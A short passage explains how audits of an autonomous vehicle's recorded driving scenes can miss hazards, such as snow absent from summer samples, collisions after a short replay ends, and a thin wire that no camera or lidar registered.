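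An audit that randomly samples scenes from last summer doesn't test snow, and a replay that ends after 5 seconds misses a collision in the sixth. The audit can also miss objects that no sensor recorded. If neither the cameras nor the lidar registered a thin wire across a driveway, the wire isn't in the raw data either, so the audit counts the scene as safe.
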